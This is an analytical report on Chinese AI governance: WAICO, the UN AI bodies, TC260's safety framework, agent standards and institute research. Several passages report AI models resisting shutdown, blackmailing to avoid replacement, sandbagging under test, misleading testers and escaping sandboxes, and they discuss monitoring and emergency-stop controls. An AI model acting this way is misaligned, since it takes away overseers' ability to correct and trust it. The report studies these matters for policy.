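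China's most concrete commitments are to the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Xi promised 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years. He also offered to set up AI cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and to give 30 countries use of a Chinese weather-warning system. His requests on safety included no comparable numbers. On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued an action plan with measures in eight areas, including data, computing power and open source, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

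| Text | On safety | On development, sovereignty and access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initiative, October 2023 | Human control; testing by level of risk; action against terrorist misuse; prudence with military AI | Equal rights to develop AI; no exclusive groups or coercive measures; open source; a larger voice for developing countries |
| Ding at Davos, January 2025 | Working brakes; strong rules with the UN at the centre | Technology should not be a game for rich countries |
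| Li in Shanghai, July 2025 | Hallucinations, deepfakes and proliferation; a balance between development and security | Universal access; joint innovation; a new international organisation |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Risk assessment; shared information on threats; emergency response; traceable AI services | Infrastructure and data for developing countries; fewer technology barriers; open source |
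| Xi in Shanghai, July 2026 | Human control; early warning; measures against loss of control | No overstretching of national security; open source; training and other aid |

### American AI as a risk to China

By September 2026, China had more specific worries about AI than these texts show. According to DigiChina, the two countries took tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models before the July conference. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article that presented American models as a threat to Chinese infrastructure.

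The article matters for the dialogue because it presents the United States as a source of AI risk, although one would expect a security ministry to emphasise foreign dangers. American officials have talked mostly about terrorists, accidents and misunderstandings. A promise to keep powerful models away from criminals would not restrict the American government's use of them, which is presumably what a Chinese security official would fear.

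The foreign ministry kept to its general position that month, which stresses respect and the United Nations. That position lets China accept the dialogue without accepting an American account of the danger or agreeing that two countries should decide how AI is governed for everyone.

### The UN bodies and the AI summits

In the Action Plan, China backed two new UN bodies by name, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, and both deal only with civilian AI. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise existing research in an annual report. The Global Dialogue is a meeting for governments, companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled its first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

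Neither can regulate anyone. The panel is meant to give governments a common account of the evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change. This would help American and Chinese negotiators who disagree about how likely a danger is. But the panel's members rely on what others have published, and companies don't publish everything they know about their most capable models.

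The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park are less formal. They continued in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland is due to host the next one in 2027. China took part in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement on safety. In Paris, China signed the joint declaration and the United States refused. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

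The summits have therefore been more reliable at bringing the two countries together than at producing commitments. They have no permanent secretariat to follow up on promises, and each host chooses the theme. Since Bletchley, hosts have shifted the focus from safety towards investment and development, which suits both China's emphasis on access and the Trump administration's dislike of regulation.

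### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile built a body of its own. In 2023, it wanted discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. Less than two years later, Premier Li proposed a new organisation. *China's Premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (Cyprus Mail, 2025), a Reuters report, says he called AI governance fragmented. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reports that he also warned AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Trump administration had announced plans to cut AI regulation only days before, so Li could present China as the more cooperative power.

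The result is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO is not part of the United Nations, but its members undertake to uphold the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of China's Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

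Founding membership had grown to 38 countries by November. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, Guo said that China was the first country to ratify it and was still working to get the organisation running, according to the business newspaper Yicai. No other country had therefore ratified it in the sixteen weeks after the signing. Russia's government has since accepted the agreement. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the report may mix up the two dates.

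WAICO's members have met in Beijing, at what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the organisation's first summit. Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics there, and one of them denounced the use of AI by the United States and Israel in war against Iran and criticised "unilateral coercive measures". Speeches like this would make US membership hard to defend in Washington even if the administration liked the organisation's aims.

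Most of those aims concern development. Klerk.ru lists exchanging experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, conducting joint research and education, and using AI in industry and medicine. The news agency Tatar-inform adds widening access to AI and promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy systems. Guo said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation with the Global South and on building capacity there. Safety is part of the mandate, but neither Guo nor the press accounts of the agreement mention any power to test models, inspect companies or investigate incidents.

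An opinion article in The Business Times points out that no member of the G7 or the European Union was among the first 29 signatories. It argues that the West should not dismiss WAICO as mere show, because the organisation can influence how countries use AI without any formal authority. This seems right about the spread of Chinese technology. If officials in thirty countries learn about AI in Chinese courses and build their public services on Chinese models, they will adopt Chinese standards too. Schaefer calls China's offer more attractive than its earlier attempts at technology governance, but wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that WAICO is gaining support.

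China has tried to broaden Waico's membership. It invited the European Commission to join, according to a Brussels news outlet cited by the Azerbaijani newspaper Zerkalo. The EU had already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains for chips and AI. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Ambassador Xie Feng also invited the United States, in an article for the Party newspaper People's Daily. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* relays his argument that the two countries can compete and cooperate at the same time. China stood to benefit from either answer, since a refusal would make Beijing look open and an acceptance would give a young Chinese-led organisation enormous prestige.

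### Washington's objection

In Shenzhen, days after Xie's article, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", which made US acceptance look very unlikely. His administration has held this position since 2025. Kratsios, his science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to bring AI under central control. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Two Americans sit on the panel anyway, as do two Chinese experts.

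The administration gave its reasons in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, where it complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The second complaint has some merit. An international body could well adopt rules that suit Beijing if each country has one vote and China is the largest donor. The first complaint applies more to possible future rules than to what existing bodies can do, since none of them can order a company to change a model.

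China has responded by repeating that AI concerns everyone. Guterres made much the same case in Shanghai when he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Neither reply addresses the American worry about who would write the rules. Chinese officials have not offered, for example, a voting system that would protect American companies from hostile majorities, or an exemption for rules on political content. Without such an offer, an American administration of either party would probably hesitate to join.

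The US objection still leaves room for some cooperation. Washington endorsed the New Delhi declaration and agreed to a bilateral dialogue in the same year that it voted against the panel. It seems to object mainly to permanent institutions that claim authority, and much less to voluntary statements or direct talks.

### What an effective body would need

All of these bodies can be judged against the two examples Ding gave at Davos, nuclear safety and biosecurity, which he said the United Nations had managed effectively for decades. The two fields have very different institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs its own inspectors, who visit nuclear sites under agreements with the countries concerned, and the United States and the Soviet Union were both members from its start in 1957. The treaty that bans biological weapons has only a small support office and no inspectors,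 so its members must largely trust one another to comply.

The AI bodies resemble the biological treaty much more than the nuclear agency. To judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, an organisation would need technical staff who can test it themselves. The UN panel has eminent part-time members, and the summits have whatever experts a host can assemble. WAICO could hire specialists, but under its stated priorities, they would train officials and run development projects. Governments also have to compete for good evaluators with AI companies, which pay far more.

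The staff would then need models to test. Anyone can download and study an open-weight Chinese model, but most of the leading American models are closed, and outsiders can study them only as far as the developer allows. CAISI gets deeper access through voluntary agreements with companies. An international body with Chinese officials on its staff would have a much harder time getting such agreements, because American companies would worry about their trade secrets and the US government about national security. Testing models only after their release would also be too late for some purposes, since companies use their newest systems internally first.

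Membership is the largest obstacle. WAICO includes China but not the United States, while the international network of government testing bodies to which CAISI belongs includes the United States but not China. The United Nations includes both, but Washington opposes giving it a role in governing AI. A body missing one of the two countries would lack access to many of the most important models, however many other members it had, and could not reassure either country about what the other was doing.

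## What do China's official safety frameworks say, and have they become rules?

The most detailed official Chinese account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published every September since 2024. In the latest version, TC260 describes AI systems that deceive their testers and break out of test environments, and asks whether self-improving AI could outpace human control. Chinese companies don't have to follow the framework's advice. AI companies' legal duties in China mostly concern what their products tell the public. By September 2026, regulators had only begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence.

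### Who writes the framework?

TC260 writes the AI Safety Governance Framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), with help from other organisations. Contributors to version 3.0 included an academy for cyberspace research, the CAC's data and technology centre, and research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The South Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (OhmyNews, 2026) puts the number of participating organisations at 26. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that Alibaba and Huawei contributed to version 2.0. Companies also help write TC260's narrower guides. A draft TC260 guide on AI applications (2026) lists Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and two large state banks among its drafters.

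Companies that build the models have seen the framework's recommendations and presumably accept them, which makes the framework harder to dismiss as only what regulators would like. The companies have also had a chance to object to any recommendation that would be expensive to follow.

The framework has never been law. Mark's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024) described version 1.0 as non-binding guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said the same of version 3.0 on state television, but added that regulators can measure companies against it (CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). If he is right, a company could ignore the framework without breaking the law, but would risk trouble with the CAC, which also approves new chatbots for public release.

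Sheehan and Singer think TC260's framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience. They point out that TC260 released version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly met only a week later, and that version 1.0 had already led to domestic standards. However, TC260 has issued every version in English as well as Chinese. Version 1.0 was also meant to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments, according to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).

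Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026, again at the opening of cybersecurity week, this time in the eastern city of Jinan. Beijing put it to diplomatic use the next day, nine days before the summit in Washington. When a reporter asked about American researchers' warnings that AI could kill people on a vast scale, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited the new framework as part of China's response (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)). A text written mainly for Chinese engineers is better evidence of official concern than one written for foreigners, and the timing only slightly weakens the case that this framework was written mainly for those engineers.

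### What changed between the versions?

| Subject | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first; emergency shutdown mechanisms | Some models have already resisted shutdown and misled testers; AI has begun to improve itself |
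| Weapons and cyberattack | AI lowers the skill needed for weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks | Extremists could learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons; developers should keep such data out of training | Unskilled attackers gain advanced tools; agents may attack networks unprompted |
| Open-weight models | No separate account of their risks | Flaws spread to later models; criminals can train malicious versions | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy; closed models are hard to audit |
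| International cooperation | Consensus among governments | Sharing information about new threats | Full use of WAICO and similar platforms; closer alignment of rules and standards; study of shared norms on catastrophic risk |

TC260's account of loss of control has changed the most. In 2024, it said it could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources on its own, replicate, become self-aware and seek power, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). A year later, it added the possibility of an abrupt jump in intelligence and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It also recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

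TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes much of this as already happening. It cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. It also mentions models that escaped their test environment and broke into real systems outside it to get a better score. TC260 does not name the models or their makers, but the last description fits an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face.

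Chinese regulators thus seem to draw some of their evidence from what American companies and researchers disclose. If so, American openness about accidents affects Chinese policy even if the two governments have no agreement. The concern extends beyond the committee. The Standard reported that, two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, the senior CAC official Wang Lihong called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real-world systems.

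The strongest warning is in the preface, where TC260 writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" tendency, with models that learn and improve themselves recursively. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed human foresight and control. On the next page, TC260 describes promoting AI innovation and development as "the first priority". In the same sentence, it calls for giving development and safety equal weight, and makes preventing risk the starting point and ultimate aim of governance.

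Chinese officials often balance phrases like this and would probably deny any contradiction. An official could cite the sentence to support either a faster release or a longer test, but it puts innovation first. The warning about recursive self-improvement is also mild, since it doesn't specify when a developer should stop or what a regulator should look for.

In Principle 1.5, TC260 follows the leadership closely. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same list that Xi had used in Shanghai two months earlier. But TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle in September 2025, ten months before Xi used the phrase specifically about AI.

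The main advance on weapons came in version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer consider its passage on nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed admission that AI training data includes information with military uses. TC260's remedy was to exclude sensitive data from training. This would help only in part. TC260 also warned that terrorists could get the knowledge from models that look up documents while they answer, and these models don't need to have seen the documents in training.

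Version 3.0 covers cyberattacks in more detail. TC260 distinguishes attackers who can now give orders in plain language from agents that decide on their own to attack while pursuing a legitimate task. It adds that the uneven development of AI upsets the balance of cyber capabilities. This presumably refers to countries as well as criminals, since the minister of state security had the day before described American models as a threat to Chinese infrastructure.

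Open-weight models are a more delicate subject for a Chinese committee because so many Chinese companies publish them. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of these models, but its only technical remedy, a stronger assessment of how security flaws spread, was unsatisfying. In version 3.0, TC260 compares open and closed models in a single paragraph. It concedes that people can strip the safeguards from an open model and that nobody can update every copy, then criticises closed models because their makers alone decide the safety rules, which outsiders can hardly check. Both criticisms are fair, and together they put the leading American and Chinese companies on the same footing.

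The passages on international cooperation have become more specific, but in ways that Washington dislikes. TC260 now wants WAICO and other "authoritative" and open platforms to play a full part, and it wants governments to align their rules and technical standards. It also wants to study common norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. American officials have no reason to object to that subject, and TC260 does not say that WAICO has to write the norms.

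### How does version 3.0 classify and grade risks?

TC260 sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks arise when people misuse AI, or when agents and robots malfunction. The third class covers effects on society, the environment and ethics, including AI escaping human control.

English readers can easily misunderstand the scheme. TC260's bilingual document uses one Chinese word for the third class, but its English headings translate it as "secondary" in one chapter and "derivative" in another. A bigger difficulty is the word *anquan*, which can mean both safety and security but which TC260 always translates as "safety". As a result, "AI safety" in the English text also covers matters that an American official would classify as censorship or national security. According to OhmyNews, the risks in version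 3.0 include illegal information that endangers state ideology, "cognitive warfare" and the loss of cultural diversity.

The framework also covers export controls. In item 2.1.4(c), listed among the inherent risks under computing infrastructure and the operating environment, TC260 writes that "certain countries" use technological monopolies, export controls and other coercive measures to obstruct development and maliciously cut the global AI supply chain. It warns of a sudden loss of chips, software, tools and services as a result.

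OhmyNews calls this the most remarkable clause in the document, but version 1.0 contained much the same item in 2024. The item fits poorly under inherent risks, which TC260 defines as defects and weaknesses in the technology, since American export licensing is neither. It was probably put there because Chinese officials regard a secure supply of chips as part of *anquan* and the committee had to include it somewhere. Appendix 3, on trustworthy AI, goes further into foreign policy. According to OhmyNews, its criteria include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

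Chinese negotiators who want to discuss chip controls can therefore cite a technical text as well as Xi's speech. American negotiators could reply that the same text lists dozens of risks unrelated to trade.

The grading scheme is meant to help regulators decide how much attention a system deserves. TC260 grades a system by the setting in which people use it, how intelligent it is, and how widely it is used. The same model could therefore receive a low grade in an office and a high one in a hospital. Version 3.0 has five levels of risk, with more detailed rules to follow for each industry, according to OhmyNews.

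China's criteria include a model's level of intelligence, so OhmyNews oversimplifies when it concludes that the United States looks at how powerful a model is, while China looks at what it does. But the two approaches differ enough to cause trouble. The June 2026 executive order in Washington uses a benchmark of cyber capabilities to identify frontier models, so a model could be a "covered" system for the Americans and only a medium risk for a Chinese regulator. Sheehan and Singer report that, ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the scheme into a formal standard.

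Appendix 2 sets out how to manage an agent from its creation to its retirement. As OhmyNews describes it, an organisation should:

- give each agent an identity of its own, so that people can trace what it does
- grant it only the permissions that its task requires
- have a human approve any high-risk operation
- withdraw its credentials when it is retired, and clear up any processes still running.

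OhmyNews compares this to managing staff, from hiring to dismissal. Most of these measures are good computer security, and an inspector could check whether a company has taken them. They work less well against the behaviour TC260 describes elsewhere in the document. A list of permissions restrains an agent that makes mistakes, but a model that finds a flaw in the system can get around the list. Developers therefore also need to test what the model will try to do, and such tests are much harder to write into a standard.

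The framework is also meant to help companies. TC260 proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under supervision. OhmyNews reports that the sandboxes have entry requirements for each sector and conditions under which participants are exempt from liability. Regulators could learn a lot about agents from these trials, but companies could also use them to avoid the rules if officials let in too many products that are already close to the market.

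### From the agent policy to a mandatory standard

The framework comes closest to becoming law in the area of AI agents. On 8 May 2026, the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry jointly issued a policy on agents. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, this is the first time China has treated agents as a separate subject of governance rather than as another use of language models.

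In the policy, the three agencies name "operational loss of control" as a risk. They want developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. They also want users to know what an agent decides by itself and to keep the final say. The Standard's Reuters report presents these as requirements. A Chinese legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) more cautiously describes the text as a policy document that shows where regulation is heading.

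The difference matters when something goes wrong. The Mondaq commentary gives the example of a customer service AI agent that is meant only to look up orders but also has permission to issue refunds, and issues one. Any liability for the company would come from existing law on contracts, data protection and civil wrongs, though the policy could help a court decide what precautions the company should have taken.

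Binding requirements are to come through standards. In the same policy, the agencies supported mandatory standards for AI agents in health care, transport, the media and public safety, according to the translation in *China's first policy framework for AI* (2026). A few days later, TC260's working group on AI safety met in Shanghai to discuss 16 proposed national standards, with more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations attending (Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026)).

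By the end of July, regulators had approved a project to develop a mandatory national standard for AI agents, and standard setters had published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with one another and with outside tools (MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026)). Brian Tse, who heads the AI safety research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that the mandatory standard would be the world's first of its kind.

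Most Chinese national standards are recommendations, but Chinese law forbids companies from selling products or providing services that fail a mandatory one. If the standard required a working emergency stop, for example, companies could not legally offer an agent without one.

It is less clear whether the standard will deal with loss of control at all. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, in Concordia AI's newsletter, describes a TC260 report on threats from agents that proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next one or two years. The report mostly covers practical dangers, such as data leaks, agents that use tools without permission, and failures that spread from one agent to the next. But it also includes limits on how independently agents may act and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about human control.

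Labelling is a precedent for how fast this could happen. TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement version 1.0 in January 2025, four months after the framework. By that September, a mandatory standard required companies to label AI-generated text, images and video. A similar pace would bring agent rules in 2027. Labelling was easier, though, because the CAC had required labels on some synthetic content since 2023, and anyone can see whether a label is there.

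### What public AI services must do

China's firmest requirements took effect in August 2023, with its rules on generative AI services. Companies that offer these services to the Chinese public must assess their security and register them with the authorities. According to The Standard, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the rules, then released several major products soon afterwards. Beijing was therefore willing to hold back a fashionable technology until it had rules, even though American companies were well ahead.

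TC260's 2024 test specification shows what the CAC wanted to control. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Its model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer. The second limit stops a chatbot from passing by refusing to discuss politics or history altogether. The list of risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values" and continues with discrimination, breaches of business secrecy and violations of other people's rights, but it does not include loss of control.

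The 2023 rules also leave out companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally to write code or run experiments before any of the rules' duties apply. Recursive self-improvement would most likely begin with this kind of internal use.

Enforcement has followed the same priorities. In June 2025, the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against AI misuse, which targeted problems such as unregistered services, missing labels and apps that create fake nude pictures. In July 2026, China added rules on AI ethics, agents and human-like AI. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao sees these as a move from broad principles towards detailed rules based on risk. The rules on human-like AI respond to emotional dependence on machines, a danger that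 TC260 had named in version 2.0, and ban AI partners for minors.

### Is there a Chinese AI law?

China has no general AI law, and it isn't clear when it will get one. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the plan for 2025. Chinese scholars have written a model law, but it has no official status. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Research is an early stage of Chinese lawmaking, and the foreign ministry does not draft this kind of law.

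Meanwhile, the legislature has added AI to existing laws. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI but creates no new binding obligations for AI developers, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC can hold back on new laws without losing influence, because it can steer the field through TC260's yearly updates.

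Recommendations are easier to update than laws. TC260 can rewrite its framework within a year, while a statute passed in 2024 would have contained little about agents. But nobody can rely on companies to follow a recommendation, least of all a foreign government. If Beijing promised Washington that Chinese companies would test their models for a particular danger, it would currently have to make those tests mandatory first or rely on the CAC's informal power over companies.

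In September 2025, TC260 published guidelines for classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. They are among its less prominent texts but may be useful to the dialogue, because they give Chinese officials a scale for judging how serious an incident is. The September 2026 agreement on an incident channel does not define such a scale. According to AI Safety in China, however, the guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks.

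### What do Chinese developers test and publish?

Outsiders know less about safety testing at Chinese companies than about the rules. Companies submit their security assessments to regulators but don't have to publish them, so they may have run tests without making the results public. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments that include testing their models by attacking them.

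The industry ministry's institute CAICT is central to these commitments and to safety evaluations, according to AI Safety in China. It has also published the full results of its security tests of coding models for the first time. This is useful because when developers test their own models, readers can always suspect them of leaving out bad results.

DeepSeek has been fairly candid about the risks of its R1 model. In a 2025 *Nature* article, the company rated the model's safety as moderate and admitted that users could trick it into giving dangerous instructions. It also acknowledged that others could weaken a public model's safeguards through further training. DeepSeek had released R1 as an open-weight model months earlier, so it could no longer withdraw the model by the time readers learned of these weaknesses.

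Chinese companies may be changing how they release models. In September 2026, AI Safety in China highlighted Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3. Releasing a model in stages gives its developer time to find problems before the weights become permanently available. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has written the most detailed Chinese proposal for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, but companies don't have to follow it.

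Independent tests from 2026 suggest that Chinese developers need such procedures. The Standard reports that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not answer Reuters' questions about it. TC260 described this kind of behaviour the following month. However, a sandbox can fail because its builders made a mistake, and one incident is weak evidence of how often a model would try to bypass one.

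Concordia AI, which tracked 47 frontier models from around the world, also found that leading ones could discover software flaws by themselves and that AI had begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement (HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026)). Its risk indices rose severalfold in the summer of 2026. These findings make it harder for Chinese officials to treat the dangers of their own country's models as distant, although a global survey like this does not show that Chinese models are more dangerous than American ones.

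China relies on duties placed on developers, official standards and outside tests. It has not adopted the independent monitors inside AI laboratories that some American companies now favour. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks, and that the science of measuring these risks was immature everywhere.

### Which concerns have become duties?

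| Concern | Position in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Political and other prohibited content | Duty: security assessment and registration before a public launch |
| Unmarked AI-generated content | Duty: mandatory labels since September 2025 |
| Dependence on human-like AI | Duty: rules of July 2026, with a ban on AI partners for minors |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | Policy of May 2026; mandatory standard in preparation |
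| Knowledge about weapons of mass destruction | Recommendation to keep sensitive data out of training |
| Open-weight models without safeguards | Recommendation to assess how flaws spread |
| Loss of control and recursive self-improvement | Recommendation of emergency stops; a warning in the preface |

The concerns at the top of the table are older, and the CAC already had the powers and staff to deal with them. They are also easy to test for. An inspector can ask a chatbot a forbidden question and read the answer, but nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a model would resist shutdown in circumstances its developers did not foresee. The lack of binding rules on loss of control is therefore weak evidence that Beijing doesn't take the danger seriously, and better evidence that Chinese companies do not yet have to act on it. American companies are in a similar position at the federal level,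 where testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is voluntary.

The agent standard will be the best test of whether this is changing. If TC260 limits the standard to identities, permissions and data leaks, it will mostly extend ordinary cybersecurity to a new product. The standard would create China's first legal duty aimed directly at loss of control if it required developers to show they can interrupt an agent that is working against its instructions.

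## What do government-affiliated institutes in China write about AI risk and the United States?

Researchers at several Chinese institutes write that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but few ask anything specific of the United States. The two institutes under the industry ministry write mainly about growth. University scholars make most of the requests to Washington. They want regular technical contact and fewer sanctions, but disagree about how much the two countries should try to do together.

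| Body | Who supervises or backs it | Whom it serves or advises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAICT | Industry ministry | The ministry, and companies that use its tests |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Industry ministry | Government departments and industry associations |
| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | Ministry of State Security, according to most foreign specialists | The leadership, on foreign policy and security |
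| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) | State Council | The Party and the government, on a wide range of subjects |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | AI developers, through research and tests |
| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | Tsinghua University | Ministries that commission its research, among them foreign affairs, science and finance |
| Institute for AI International Governance | Tsinghua University | The State Council, through its head, Xue Lan |
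| Center for Global AI Innovative Governance | Fudan University | Publishes policy reports in Chinese and English |

The university centres belong in this list because Chinese universities are close to the state. Singer, Elmgren and Guest explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that university presidents are generally Party officials and academics often bring policy ideas to the leadership.

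### Safety in the service of growth

CAICT published two long reports on AI in January 2026. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, which covers safety governance, its researchers argue that the industry can keep growing only if companies build safety into their products. They also think that governments around the world have moved on from broad worries about AI to the risks that hold businesses back, a view that suits an institute under an industry ministry. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, a bank and a coal research institute helped with the report. Most of the advice concerns practical problems such as contaminated training data, software flaws and invented answers. In CAICT's own tests, language models made things up at least 10 per cent of the time.

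About one page in 44 deals with models that resist human control. CAICT cites the American group Palisade Research, which found that OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 out of 100 runs. It also cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid being switched off 84 per cent of the time. The situations were artificial, so the figures don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

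Every model that CAICT names in this passage is American. CAICT adds that reasoning models with 32 to 671 billion parameters behaved more safely when they were being tested, but it doesn't name them. The upper figure is the size of DeepSeek-R1. CAICT may have followed the published research, most of which covers American models, but a Chinese reader could easily conclude that this is a problem with foreign models.

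Most of the remedies CAICT recommends also come from abroad. They include techniques from Anthropic, OpenAI and Western research groups, such as misleading a model about whether it is in a test, or monitoring the reasoning it writes down before it answers. At the end of the report, CAICT's researchers consider a distant future in which AI surpasses human intelligence and perhaps becomes self-aware. They say it is very uncertain whether such systems would act in line with human interests, and they want more global cooperation, but they make no request to the US government. They describe American policy neutrally, saying that federal lawmaking is cautious and that California and New York have new safety laws.

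CAICT has more influence through its work with companies. By the time of the report, 22 companies had signed the voluntary safety commitments it drafted. In July 2025, 18 of the signatories published some details of their safety practices.

CAICT's other January report, *人工智能产业发展研究报告*, covers the AI industry and mostly celebrates more capable AI, although the institute also published a warning about AI beyond human control that month. Only about nine pages deal with safety governance. CAICT estimated that China's core AI industry was worth over 900 billion yuan in 2024, up 24 per cent in a year, and expected it to pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. The researchers describe an "arms race" in computing power that will increasingly depend on electricity, and expect the power use of the world's largest AI clusters to grow about fourfold a year. They present DeepSeek as evidence that Chinese developers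 can innovate with limited resources.

CCID has even less to do with severe risk. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and does some work for the defence industry. An April 2025 slide deck from its think tank, 赛迪智库 (2025), covers the market for general-purpose AI, competition between countries and the path China's industry should take. It lists the American plan to spend $500 billion on data centres alongside European and Japanese investments. The same overview mentions international cooperation on governance as one of several things that governments are promoting.

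The institute of Xue Lan, one of China's best-known advocates of AI safety, also puts development first. Its annual review, *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025), opens with technology, infrastructure and the open-source boom. An outsider who read only the safety passages would badly misjudge these institutes' priorities.

### What the laboratories test

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a more technical approach to severe risk. It wrote its framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, and put it into practice in July 2025. For each danger, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, consider where a model is deployed, where the threat comes from and which capabilities make the harm possible. They identify seven areas:

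- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research and development by AI systems
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems.

The first three areas cover ways people could misuse a model, and the other four cover what models might do on their own. The laboratory's report is a technical assessment and makes no diplomatic proposal. But American evaluators would recognise most of its categories, which would help if the two governments ever compared test methods.

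Zhou Bowen, who directs the laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the angle of the line when one is plotted against the other. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, credits his laboratory with some of the best safety research in China. However, it finds that the way the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1, its "safe by design" model, doesn't obviously differ from how other developers train theirs.

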